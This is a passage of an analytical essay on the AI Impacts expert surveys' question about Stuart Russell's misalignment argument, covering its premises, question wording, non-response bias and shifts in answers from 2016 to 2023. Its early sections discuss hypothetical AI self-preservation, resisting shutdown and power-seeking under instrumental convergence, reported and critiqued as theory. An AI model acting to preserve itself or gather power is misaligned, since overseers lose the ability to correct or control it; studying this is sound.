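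Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and page space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises, the designers gain at first, but the gains soon level off and then turn into losses.

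The best possible total in this example is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. This loss is much milder than the drop from 5 to 0 in the example with x and y. An incomplete objective therefore leads to disaster only if it omits something that people cannot do without or something that can become very bad. Russell's claim that the solution "may be" highly undesirable is consistent with this.

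Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that if the person can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals, the robot can produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between replacements. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposed a related remedy in which machines are uncertain about their true objective. He expects this uncertainty to make them more controllable and deferential. For example, a machine that suspected y might matter would have a reason to ask before using it up.

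### Self-preservation and resources

The example with x and y does not depend on Russell's second premise, because the machine did not resist anyone or try to get more than its 10 units. The second premise gives a reason to expect a capable machine to do both, which would make it harder to correct and put more of what people value at risk.

*Institutional AI* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. More hardware produces more digits, and a switched-off machine produces none. The machine therefore has a reason to acquire resources and remove threats, although neither is its goal. The same holds for many other goals, and philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence. The paper also cites some mathematical support, a theorem that optimal behaviour tends to involve seeking power in environments with certain symmetries.

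The second premise is the most disputed part of the argument, and Russell states it more boldly than the rest. He writes that the utility function "may" be misaligned, but that "any" sufficiently capable system "will" prefer to survive and gather resources. The second premise also seems to assume a system that pursues a goal over time. Survival is of little use to a system that answers a single question and then stops. This point is close to Etzioni's complaint that people confuse intelligence with autonomy.

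Even a system that does pursue goals over time could want more resources without threatening humanity. The π machine, for example, could satisfy the premise by renting another server. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this kind of objection, arguing that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that the leading defences, including the theorems about power, do not establish one.

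In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting behaviour. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, since money, for example, is more useful than a laboratory for some purposes and less useful for others. He argues that the claim becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the premise is more reliable for the very powerful systems that Bostrom and Russell worry about than for ordinary ones, but researchers cannot yet test those powerful systems.

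Many AI researchers seem to have similar doubts. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), rated how likely it was that some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent put below an even chance, while 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. An unexpected method need not be harmful, and systems in 2043 may not be "sufficiently capable" in Russell's sense. Still, the answers suggest that a researcher can take the King Midas part of the argument seriously without accepting the part about power.

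### The three questions and their options

The 2016 questionnaire, which readers can find in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, and the 2022 questionnaire use the same excerpt, questions and options. The first question is "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The second asks "How valuable is it to work on this problem today", compared with other problems in AI, and the third asks how hard the problem is by the same comparison. Each has five possible answers:

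| Important problem? | Value of working on it today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | Much less valuable | Much easier |
| No, not an important problem | Less valuable | Easier |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | As valuable as other problems | As hard as other problems |
| Yes, a very important problem | More valuable | Harder |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | Much more valuable | Much harder |

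Only the second question contains the word "today". A researcher could call the problem important but less valuable to work on today than other problems, perhaps because nobody can make progress until more capable systems exist. Many respondents in 2016 gave that pair of answers.

All three questions refer to a single problem, which has no name in the excerpt or the questions. Grace and colleagues call it "the alignment problem" in their report on the 2023 survey, which kept the same three questions. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 had to decide whether the problem was incomplete objectives, machines that resist being switched off, or both. Answers to the third question are especially hard to interpret when they come from people who had just answered "not a real problem". By "much easier", they might have meant that engineers could solve the problem quickly or that there was nothing to solve.

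The second-highest answer to the first question was "a very important problem", but the results table that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 gives it as "an important problem". Alexander copied that version into his post on Slate Star Codex, so his readers saw a milder answer than the one respondents had chosen.

### What a "yes" commits a respondent to

A researcher who works on content recommendation might think that companies train their systems to maximise clicks because clicks are easy to count, and that this harms users through clickbait, misinformation and polarisation, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argue. She might also find it silly to imagine a machine defending its own existence. She would then accept Russell's first premise and his mathematical claim but reject his second premise, and she could still honestly answer that his argument points at "a very important problem".

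Her answer would not be a misreading. The excerpt introduces the argument as being about highly advanced AI, but a problem in future systems can also exist in present ones, as Russell said in a part of the comment that respondents did not see. A colleague who expects superintelligent machines to disempower humanity could choose the same answer, and so could someone who gives that outcome a 1% chance but thinks even that deserves attention. The published totals do not separate these three views.

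A respondent could therefore answer "yes" without believing that HLMI is near, that machines will seek power or that catastrophe is likely. But a "yes" does imply that the respondent thought the passage raised a problem of at least moderate importance. This is informative because a researcher who thought the whole subject was science fiction could have chosen either of two "no" answers.

Alexander's post reads too much into the answers to the Russell question. He combined his 70% figure from that question with two other results from the 2016 survey: half of the experts gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, and about 40% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely right than wrong. He multiplied these figures and estimated that about 14% of experts believed AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile". He presented this as a rough guess and noted that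 he had no individual answers with which to check how the three views overlapped. But the 70% does not belong in the calculation, because Russell's excerpt does not mention hostility, and rating a problem as moderately important does not indicate how likely the respondent thinks it is to occur.

The organisers did ask about belief in their question on the intelligence explosion. They presented the argument that feedback from AI-run research could make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years, and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The five possible answers range from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%). A respondent who thinks the argument is wrong but the topic important would have to choose a low band on this question, but would answer "yes" to the Russell question.

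Even this wording is somewhat ambiguous. The argument says that the feedback "could" speed up progress, so someone might call the argument correct while doubting that the speed-up will happen. Alexander noticed that respondents were much less inclined to expect machines to become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, and wondered whether they thought the argument was logically sound but did not expect the speed-up in practice. The difference in time spans may also explain some of the gap. Still, the item measures confidence in a specific claim, which the Russell question does not. A survey would have to ask for a separate probability for each premise to find out which parts of Russell's argument researchers accept.

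In 2022 the organisers added a question that comes closer to what Russell feared. According to the questionnaire published by AI Impacts, they asked how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They did ask for a probability, but of an outcome, so a respondent could give a high number without accepting either of Russell's premises.

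## Who was invited, who answered and who did not

In 2022, 82% of the researchers who answered the Russell question called the problem at least moderately important. But the organisers had emailed about 4,271 people, and roughly five in six answered no questions. If the non-respondents took the problem much less seriously than those who replied, 82% would be a poor estimate for machine learning researchers in general.

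### From author lists to inboxes

In 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors, of whom 352 (21%) responded. To encourage answers, they offered a payment, promised confidentiality and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes. They did not mention the survey's content or goals in the invitation, whereas Müller and Bostrom had told invitees the full title of Bostrom's book. The welcome page, which AI Impacts has put online, describes "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and does not mention dangers from AI.

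The conferences' author lists were an impartial but narrow source of respondents. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning rather than all of AI. Many are also fairly new to the work. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career. Publishing at these conferences shows that someone can build or analyse AI systems, but not that they have studied how those systems might affect society.

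The procedure for 2022, as AI Impacts describes it, had more steps:

1. The organisers listed all authors at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences.
2. They divided the authors at random between their own survey and another team's.
3. They looked for email addresses in the conference papers, in other public data and in the records of two earlier surveys.
4. They emailed the roughly 4,271 people they could reach, sent reminders, and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August.
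5. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

Randomly splitting the authors between surveys halved the number of possible respondents but did not make them less typical. The reminders probably made the sample more typical, since people who answer only when asked again are presumably less keen on the subject than people who answer at once. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics from October 2025, Grace says 8–9% of invitees responded before the reminders and about 17% after them.

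Some of the 2022 respondents had already taken the 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They received a slightly longer questionnaire that repeated their old questions, so that the organisers could include them in a matched panel, which questions the same people in more than one year. These respondents would have recognised the topic even from a vague invitation.

For the 2023 survey, the organisers added four more publication venues, collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 92% of them. They first ran a trial, offering $50 to 5% of the people they had addresses for and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. About 18,459 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

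### Three ways to lose an answer

A researcher can be missing from the Russell results because she never responded, started the survey but dropped out, or never received the question. The counts below help distinguish these cases. Most come from the paper by Grace and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
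| Answered the question on HLMI's long-run outcome | 559 | 2,704 |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 2,650 |
| Answered a question specifically on extinction or disempowerment | 311 | 2,637 |
| Answered the question on how much to prioritise safety research | 263 | 1,329 |

Many questions received few answers because each respondent was shown a random selection of them. In 2016, for example, each respondent judged four of 32 narrow tasks, and AI Impacts lists 59 to 71 answers for each of five items about what drives AI progress. Low counts like these don't mean that people refused to answer, since in both 2022 and 2023 more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it.

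In the survey's safety section, respondents apparently received either the Russell question or the question about prioritising safety research. Since 263 people answered the prioritisation question in 2022, about 270 of the 536 who finished the survey probably answered the Russell question. In a random sample of that size, chance could easily shift the 82% by up to five points, with neither direction more likely.

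In 2022 the organisers put the questions on extinction to only a subset of respondents. Of these, 149 people estimated the chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 162 estimated the chance that this happens through a failure to control AI. The widely quoted 10% median is from the 162 answers to the second question. Random allocation should have kept this group typical of the respondents, but a median from so few answers is less precise than one from thousands. Grace correctly points out that about 95% of respondents answered one of the extinction questions, but that figure is for the 2023 survey.

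### The people who dropped out in 2022

In 2023 only 5% of respondents started the survey without finishing it. In 2022, 202 people did, or 27%.

Grace uses the low 2023 figure to defend the finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. She supposes, as a worst case, that the 5% who left were the least worried respondents of all, and that the next least worried 5% skipped the question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This is a good argument for 2023. It does not carry over to 2022, when 179 of the 738 people who started gave no answer on HLMI's long-run outcome. If all 179 were less worried than everyone who did answer, the person in the middle of the 738 would be at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers:

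(369 − 179) / 559 ≈ 0.34

A quarter of those who answered put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 0%, so the median would still be above zero but could be well below 5%.

The Russell result is more robust to the same test. If everyone who dropped out in 2022 had answered that the problem is unreal or unimportant, the 82% would fall to 0.73 × 82%, or about 60% of those who started.

Such a worst case is also unlikely, because few people seem to have left late in the survey. In the 2016 questionnaire, the question on HLMI's outcome is in the third of seven parts. The Russell question comes near the end, after parts on the inputs to AI progress and narrow tasks and just before the demographic questions. The organisers reused almost all of these questions in 2022, probably in much the same order. If so, 559 people answered the outcome question and 536 finished the survey, so only about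 23 left in between, and very few can have left because of Russell's argument.

The outcome page may have put some people off, since it gives "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome. But respondents had faced several demanding questions about dates and probabilities by then, and boredom would explain people quitting the survey early at least as well as disapproval would.

Grace also argues that aversion to questions about extinction is unlikely to explain much of the nonresponse. If those questions repelled many researchers, she would expect many to leave on reaching them, and few do. The 2022 counts support this for the survey's later pages but aren't enough to determine what happened on the earlier ones.

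### How different the missing researchers would have to be

Non-response is a much larger gap than drop-out. If x is the percentage of non-respondents who would have called Russell's problem at least moderately important, the percentage among everyone invited in 2022 is

0.17 × 82 + 0.83 × x

With x at 0 the result is 14%, and with x at 100 it is 97%. Arithmetic alone therefore rules out very little. The result is exactly 50% when

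x = (50 − 0.17 × 82) / 0.83 ≈ 43

Among respondents, 82% took the problem seriously. People who held this view were a minority of those invited only if fewer than about 43% of non-respondents shared it. Counting everyone who dropped out as a non-respondent raises that threshold to about 45%.

A gap of nearly 40 percentage points is easier to judge as a difference in willingness to answer. Suppose the invited researchers were evenly split on whether the problem matters. For 82% of respondents to say it does, about 28% of those who thought so would have had to respond, against about 6% of the others, making the first group 4.6 times as likely to respond.

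The same calculation works for smaller differences. If people who take the problem seriously are twice as likely to respond, and respondents split 82 to 18, then the population splits 41 to 18, so 69% of it takes the problem seriously. The table shows this adjustment for three results: the share in each year who called the problem at least moderately important, and the share in 2022 who chose one of the two highest answers.

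| People with this view are … times as likely to respond | At least moderately important, 2022 | At least moderately important, 2016 | Very important or higher, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 61% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 34% | 23% |

The conclusion that most researchers in 2022 considered the problem at least moderately important would hold even if researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as the others. The same conclusion for 2016 would fail if they were about 2.3 times as likely. The stronger claim, that most researchers in 2022 considered the problem very important, would fail at only 1.4 times, so it depends on the respondents being close to typical.

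### What the organisers know about non-respondents

The organisers have twice used public sources, such as academic websites, to compare people who responded with people who did not. These comparisons can help in judging how large a difference in willingness to respond is realistic.

Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents to their 2016 survey with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. (They count only 352 people as having responded, so the 406 may include some who opened the survey without giving usable answers.) Non-respondents had an average of 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for respondents, and had spent 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. Women made up 10.0% of non-respondents and 5.4% of respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but the average non-respondent had 65% more citations, and the differences in citations and years are too large to put down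 to chance. It would be fairer to say that the survey under-represented senior researchers, though it did reach some.

For 2023 they compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found similar gaps:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, although they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general.
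- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general.

Missing groups distort a survey's results only if their views differ from those of respondents, and views on extreme risk mostly differed little between groups. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations, 56% of those with over 10,000, and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. Academics and industry researchers both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. People who took their first degree in Asia gave 10%, so having too few of them would have made the results slightly less alarming. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

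None of this shows how industry or senior researchers answered the Russell question, because it all concerns extinction or the outcome of HLMI. But a rough calculation suggests that gaps of this kind could not change the Russell result much either. If 20% of respondents worked in industry, about 33% of non-respondents would. Even if industry researchers were 20 percentage points less likely than academics to call Russell's problem important, this difference in industry share would make the proportion calling it important less than three points lower among non-respondents than among respondents.

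The largest demographic gap was between academia and industry, with academics roughly 1.6 times as likely to respond. If attitudes to Russell's problem had affected response as much, the true figure for 2022 would have been about 74%, still a large majority. Attitudes could matter more than employer, though, and academic websites don't record non-respondents' views on misaligned goals. Grace and colleagues said in 2017 that they could rule out large bias from the variables they had measured but not from others. Applying these gaps to 2022 also assumes that non-respondents that year resembled those of 2016 and 2023.

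### Whether worried researchers volunteered

Invitees' opinions about risk can affect whether they respond only if they guess that the survey is about risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". It also included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, along with links to earlier surveys, so a curious or well-informed recipient could find out more. Finding out more had become easier by then because the 2016 paper was, according to Grace, the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. She replies that the linked pages did not emphasise extinction.

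In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before having to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left in protest, they would be few compared with the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

Grace tested in 2022 whether the organisers' reputation attracted respondents. She sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and none. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone had an especially high rate, and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute had an especially low one. Grace says this was not a careful experiment.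 She sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the email at the same time, because she was trying to raise the response rate.

These trials nevertheless provide some of the little evidence from 2022 itself, and they apply to the Russell question as much as to any other because they concern who enters the survey. They make it unlikely that a logo associated with AI risk attracted a great many sympathisers. The logo could still have attracted some sympathisers and repelled an equal number of sceptics, which would have shifted the answers without changing the response rate.

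People who work on AI safety were probably more likely than others to respond. Grace says so, and mentions that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. To put an upper limit on the number of safety researchers who responded, she uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% in 2023 chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. If the share was similar in 2022 and all of these people called Russell's problem important, removing them would lower the result only from 82% to about 80%.

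That limit covers only committed specialists, not everyone interested in the subject. Another 30% or so of the 2023 respondents had thought about it "a lot". They may have been more willing to take a 15-minute survey than colleagues who had never considered the subject, and nobody knows how many non-respondents would have said the same about themselves.

Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from the respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI, so concerned volunteers probably don't explain the 5% median. The respondents who had thought about the subject most gave a median of 9%.

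Two tables in the paper's appendix appear to conflict on this point. In one, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. In the next, both groups have a median of 5% for the same outcome. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one table must contain an error, unless the tables define the groups differently. The 71% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that reflection makes researchers more worried.

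The subgroup result also applies more narrowly than its place in the debate suggests. It comes from 2023 and concerns extinction, not the importance of Russell's problem. People who had thought little about the subject may also have found his argument reasonable, but that is only a guess until someone breaks down the answers to the Russell question in the same way. The result also doesn't cover researchers who did not take part because they thought the subject was nonsense.

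### Refusals on principle

Some researchers stay away on principle, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. In 2024 the organisers included a link for people to explain why they did not want to take part, and only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients used it. Two of the 12 objected, among other reasons, to the likely effects of such research, including that it might help those who want to slow AI down or might draw attention away from "systemic problems".

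Grace treats this as a sign that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused on principle, and suspects the real share is lower. Twelve people who clicked on a link are a poor basis for any percentage, but the 10% figure can be used to estimate how much a boycott would have affected the results. If 10% of the non-respondents in 2022 boycotted the survey and would all have rejected Russell's problem, and the other non-respondents shared the respondents' views, the 82% would become 75%. If the boycotters were a third of all non-respondents, it would be about 59%.

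A boycott would have to be very large to change the basic result, and the invitation gave most recipients little reason to join one. The larger uncertainty is about researchers who had no strong feelings and simply deleted the email. Those who were too busy to respond may closely resemble the respondents, but those who were bored by speculation about the future of AI may also be less impressed by Russell's argument.

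### Critics of the response rate

Some critics think a survey with a response rate below 20% can't show what a field believes, particularly on a charged subject. They note that some leading medical journals expect response rates of about 60%. Grace replies that 15% is ordinary for this kind of work. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

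That comparison is a defence against the charge that the organisers did a poor job, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Other surveys with low response rates may be biased too. The 10% prediction is also for a list as long as the one in 2023, and one would expect a somewhat higher rate from the 4,271 people invited in 2022.

The critics, for their part, sometimes write as though a low response rate were itself a measure of bias. The bias in an average is the product of two things:

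bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If respondents and non-respondents differ by 10 points, a survey with a 17% response rate is off by about 8 points, and one with a 60% response rate is off by 4. If the two groups do not differ, non-response causes no error in either survey. Because the response rate in 2022 was low, most of any difference between the groups would show up as error in the result. The critics, too, have no direct evidence of how large that difference was.

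Another objection is that the organisers depended on funders who wanted alarming answers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had encouraged the 2022 survey and was expected to help fund it until FTX went bankrupt. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey.

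Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, then reintroduce bias to satisfy the funders. This is persuasive about deliberate distortion, but less so about convictions that organisers and funders already share, which can influence the choice of survey questions without any financial incentive. Funders did not choose the names on the conference lists, however. The payments they covered probably brought in people who would not have answered out of interest alone, and so may have made the samples more representative.

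A direct test of non-response bias would be to raise the response rate in a random part of the sample and see whether the answers change. Grace suggests doing this by paying some people much more than $50. The 2023 trial came close to such a test. It offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, but the organisers soon extended the payment to the second group. If a sample with a response rate of 40% or 50% gave the same answers to the Russell question as one with 15%, the case against the 2022 result would be much weaker.

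## What researchers answered and how it changed

Among researchers who answered the Russell question, the share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54% in 2023. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer. The 2016 figures come from Grace and colleagues, the 2022 figures from AI Impacts, and the 2023 figures from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

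| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important problem? | No, not a real problem | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| | No, not an important problem | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| | Yes, moderately important | 31 | 24 | 32 |
| | Yes, very important | 34 | 37 | 41 |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| Value of working on it today | Much less valuable | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| | Less valuable | 41 | 30 | 22 |
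| | As valuable as other problems | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| | More valuable | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4 | 8 | 9 |
| Difficulty | Much easier | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| | Easier | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| | As hard as other problems | 42 | 29 | 30 |
| | Harder | 23 | 31 | 36 |
| | Much harder | 10 | 26 | 21 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median answer to each of the three questions moved up one option: from "moderately important" to "very important", from "less valuable" to "as valuable as other problems", and from "as hard as other problems" to "harder". All three medians were unchanged in 2023.

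### Important and hard, but seldom a priority

In 2022, 58% of respondents gave the problem one of the two highest ratings for importance, "very important" or above, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 40% thought it less valuable. Since 73% did not think it more valuable, at least 31% of respondents must have rated the problem very important or higher without considering it more valuable to work on than others.

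Scott Alexander noticed the same gap in the 2016 results. In his Slate Star Codex post, he compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries. On this view, researchers accept the argument but are reluctant to act on it, perhaps because they would look odd. He also offered a kinder explanation, that researchers saw a real problem but little point in working on it yet.

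The kinder explanation, that respondents thought the problem could wait, fits the wording better, since the question was about the value of work "today". In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, and a researcher who believed that could sensibly leave the problem for later. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved up from 2060 to 2047, and the share calling work on the problem less valuable than other work fell from 40% to 30%, although the share calling it very important or higher did not rise. This is roughly what we would expect if some respondents had been waiting until HLMI seemed closer. Timing can't be the main reason for the earlier change, though, because the share who thought the work less valuable fell from 63% to 40% between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast date moved by only a year.

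Difficulty could affect the answers in either direction, because a hard problem may need an early start or may not be worth working on until somebody has a promising approach.

Much of the apparent inconsistency also comes from comparing a rating with a ranking. A researcher who thinks AI has dozens of very important problems can call Russell's problem very important and still think it no more valuable to work on than the rest. Respondents ranked the problem against others only if they chose the highest answer on importance, "among the most important problems in the field". In 2022, 21% chose it, fairly close to the 27% who thought work on the problem more valuable than other work. In 2016 the figures were 5% and 8%. By either measure, only a minority of respondents put the problem near the top of the field in each year.

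Results were similar in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were "not set right" ranked seventh, below scenarios such as authoritarian control, inequality and biased decisions. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents may have rated a scenario low because they thought it unlikely or because they thought it less harmful than the others, and their answers don't show which.

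### Could the rise be chance?

Small samples can produce a rise by luck. The easiest item to test is the one on safety research, because Grace and colleagues give its sample sizes: 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, or much more, rose from 49% to 69%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two percentages is

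1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 167 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 263) ≈ 0.094

or about 9 percentage points. The observed rise of 20 points is more than twice as large. Allowing for chance, the real rise was probably somewhere between 11 and 29 points.

Neither the 2016 results table nor AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey gives the number of people who answered the Russell question. For 2022 it was probably about 273, since 536 people finished the survey and 263 answered the item on safety research instead. The 2023 counts support this subtraction, since 1,322 people rated the importance of Russell's problem and 1,329 answered the safety research item, which adds up to almost exactly the 2,650 who finished.

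The best clue for 2016 is the one percentage in the table with a decimal place. If 1.4% of respondents chose "much more valuable", that could be two people out of 138 to 148. It could also be one person out of about 70 or three out of about 215, but two out of roughly 140 is closest to the 167 who answered the item on safety research. With 140 answers in 2016 and 273 in 2022, the changes and their margins are as follows:

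| Share of respondents who … | 2016 | 2022 | Rise, in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| called the problem at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 12 | 9 |
| called it very important or higher | 39% | 58% | 19 | 10 |
| thought work on it more valuable than other work | 8% | 27% | 19 | 7 |
| thought it harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 24 | 10 |
| wanted more safety research | 49% | 69% | 20 | 9 |

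All five rises exceed their margins of error. The least certain is the rise in the share who called the problem at least moderately important, which is also the figure people quote most. The rise in the share who chose one of the two highest ratings is much more certain. Even if only 70 people had answered in 2016, its margin of error would be 13 points, well below the 19-point rise.

These margins account only for chance variation in who replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, and equally so in both years, both percentages would be too high, but most of the rise would remain.

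Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, the share of respondents who placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, a drop of 8 points with a margin of about 5. Over the same period, the share who thought working on it now was at least as valuable as other work rose from 60% to 70%, with a margin of about 6. The four publication venues added in 2023 are unlikely to explain these changes, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. One possible reason is that other problems with AI had become more prominent and competed for the highest rating, but the survey had no question about this.

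### Support for more safety research

Almost all of the change in opinion on safety research came from people at the middle of the scale. The share who wanted it to have "much more" priority rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022, while the share who wanted its priority to stay "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The share choosing "more" was 35% both times, and the share wanting less or much less hardly changed, from 13% to 11%. (The 2016 figures are AI Impacts' later ones. In the original paper, the table adds up to 47% in favour of more or much more priority, but the text gives 48%.) Support for more or much more priority was 70% in 2023, almost the same as in 2022.

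Respondents compared the priority they wanted safety research to have with the priority it had at the time. The field was larger in 2022 than in 2016, so a researcher whose ideal level had stayed the same would have had less reason to ask for more. The percentages alone therefore understate how much support grew.

But the item covers much more than Russell's problem. The organisers defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. Their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), policy research on maximising AI's public benefits, and research on long-term existential risks. A researcher could want more of the first three without being interested in the last.

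### The 5% that did not move

While ratings of Russell's problem rose, the median probability that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in all three years. Medians and means, in per cent, were:

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
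| On balance good | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 9 |

The median probability for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% between 2016 and 2022, then fell back to 9%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump straight to 10%. That nearly happened in 2022. According to AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and if about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had done so, the median would have been 10%. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% had dropped to 38%.

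The clearest lasting change was in the median probability for "extremely good", which halved between 2016 and 2022 and did not recover. Grace and colleagues describe researchers as having become "somewhat less optimistic". Even so, respondents in every year gave the two good outcomes a combined average of at least 50%.

Alexander thought the 2016 outcome figures looked much like those of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey. He was comparing medians with means, but the means were also close. The 2016 respondents gave the two bad outcomes 23% on average, and the most-cited authors gave them 21%. In 2022 the average among respondents from two mainstream machine learning conferences was 31%. Müller and Bostrom had found the same average in 2013, in a sample made up mostly of people who attended conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. The 2013 and 2022 surveys defined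 HLMI differently, however, and the 2022 respondents put somewhat less of their 31% on the worst outcome.

### Concerns built on misunderstandings

The organisers also asked to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (48%), while 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2023, the corresponding totals were 55% and 17%.

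82% called Russell's problem at least moderately important, which seems at first to contradict this. If both figures hold for respondents as a whole, at least 41% must take both views.

The answers don't contradict each other if respondents meant that people other than Russell and his readers had the misunderstandings. The question refers only to "people", and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. The 74 comments from 2016 that AI Impacts sorted support this. Thirteen respondents said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, 10 said that people overestimate what AI can already do, and 9 said that people underestimate the distance to systems that can handle open-ended tasks. Seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting. None of these complaints is an objection to Russell's argument, which does not depend on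 AGI being close.

Eleven respondents named a belief closer to Russell's subject, that AI will control people or come into conflict with them. A researcher who considers that belief a misunderstanding would probably reject Russell's second premise, on self-preservation and resources, but could still accept his point about incomplete objectives. Two respondents thought the public erred in the opposite direction by overestimating how far away strong AI is.

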